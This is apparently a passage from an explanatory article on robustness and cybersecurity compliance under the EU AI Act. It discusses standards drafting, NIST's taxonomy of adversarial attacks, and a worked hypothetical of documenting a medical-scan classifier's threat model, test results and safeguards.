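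Writing the standards quickly may also affect their quality. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI drafts could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well, with comments held over for the next edition. The first edition could therefore include a weak test even if experts had found it in the draft. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

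Under the amended Act, a product also counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers the requirements of Article 15. Encryption and regular software updates alone would not show that a classifier resists adversarial examples. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so most systems that read medical scans cannot show compliance this way.

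### What NIST says about the limits of defences

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives a provider a better technical vocabulary than Article 15 does. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which they happen. It describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples, and notes that these defences reduce accuracy, need much more computation, or both. It also warns that existing mitigations have theoretical and practical limits, and that organisations may have to trade robustness against accuracy and fairness.

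The taxonomy has no legal force in Europe. But compliance with the Act depends partly on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a provider could cite the taxonomy as evidence that the state of the art does not offer complete protection. This argument would not excuse a provider who had ignored the available defences. NIST's framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate, so neither document supplies the threshold that the Act lacks.

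### What a provider could document today

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a classifier that screens scans for a disease. A radiologist reads every scan the classifier flags and normally none of the others. The company can already use the documentation headings in prEN 18282 as a checklist: circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use.

The company first writes down its threat model. An intruder on the hospital's network could alter scans to hide disease, and a clinic that profits from treatment could alter them to show disease that isn't there. The company assumes that the attacker knows the model and can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. It explains both assumptions, then tests two versions of the classifier with AutoAttack and with an adaptive attack. The figures in this example are invented.

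| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found, unaltered | 90% | 82% |
| Diseased scans found, under attack | 2% | 60% |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged, unaltered | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The adversarially trained version misses fewer diseased scans than the ordinary version only if attackers alter more than about 12% of them. The company considers this very unlikely, so it chooses the ordinary version. It records the calculation because a regulator could reasonably ask why it rejected a version that finds 30 times as many diseased scans under attack. It should also record whether it tried combining the two versions.

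Having chosen a classifier that is easy to fool, the company has to rely on measures outside it:

- To prevent tampering, the scanner attaches a code that depends on a secret key, and the system rejects any scan whose code doesn't match.
- To detect attacks that get through, a radiologist rereads a random 5% of the scans that the classifier called healthy. If an intruder hid disease in 20 scans, there would be a 64% chance that the radiologist read at least one of them.
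- If the radiologist finds an altered scan, the hospital stops relying on the classifier, has people read every new scan, and rechecks the earlier ones.

The random rereading would require about 485 extra readings per 10,000 scans. It can reveal an attack but does little to protect any one patient, because an altered scan has only a 5% chance of being read again. The secret key doesn't stop the dishonest clinic either, because the clinic controls its own scanner. The company could deal with that risk by requiring an independent radiologist to confirm each diagnosis before treatment.

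The instructions for use should give the results for unaltered scans, broken down by patient group, and the results under attack, with the attack budget and the attacker's assumed knowledge. The company could write that someone who knows the model and can make changes of up to 4/255 can reduce the share of diseased scans found from 90% to 2% or less. "Or less" is necessary because a stronger attack might reduce the share further. Describing the model as "resistant to adversarial attacks" would be misleading. The same file should say when the company will repeat the tests, such as after retraining or when researchers publish a better attack.

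Nobody can yet promise the company that this would satisfy Article 15. The company's best argument is that the Act permits some remaining risk and that the company has given a reason for each choice. Its weakest point is the 2%, because its case then depends entirely on keeping attackers away from the scans.
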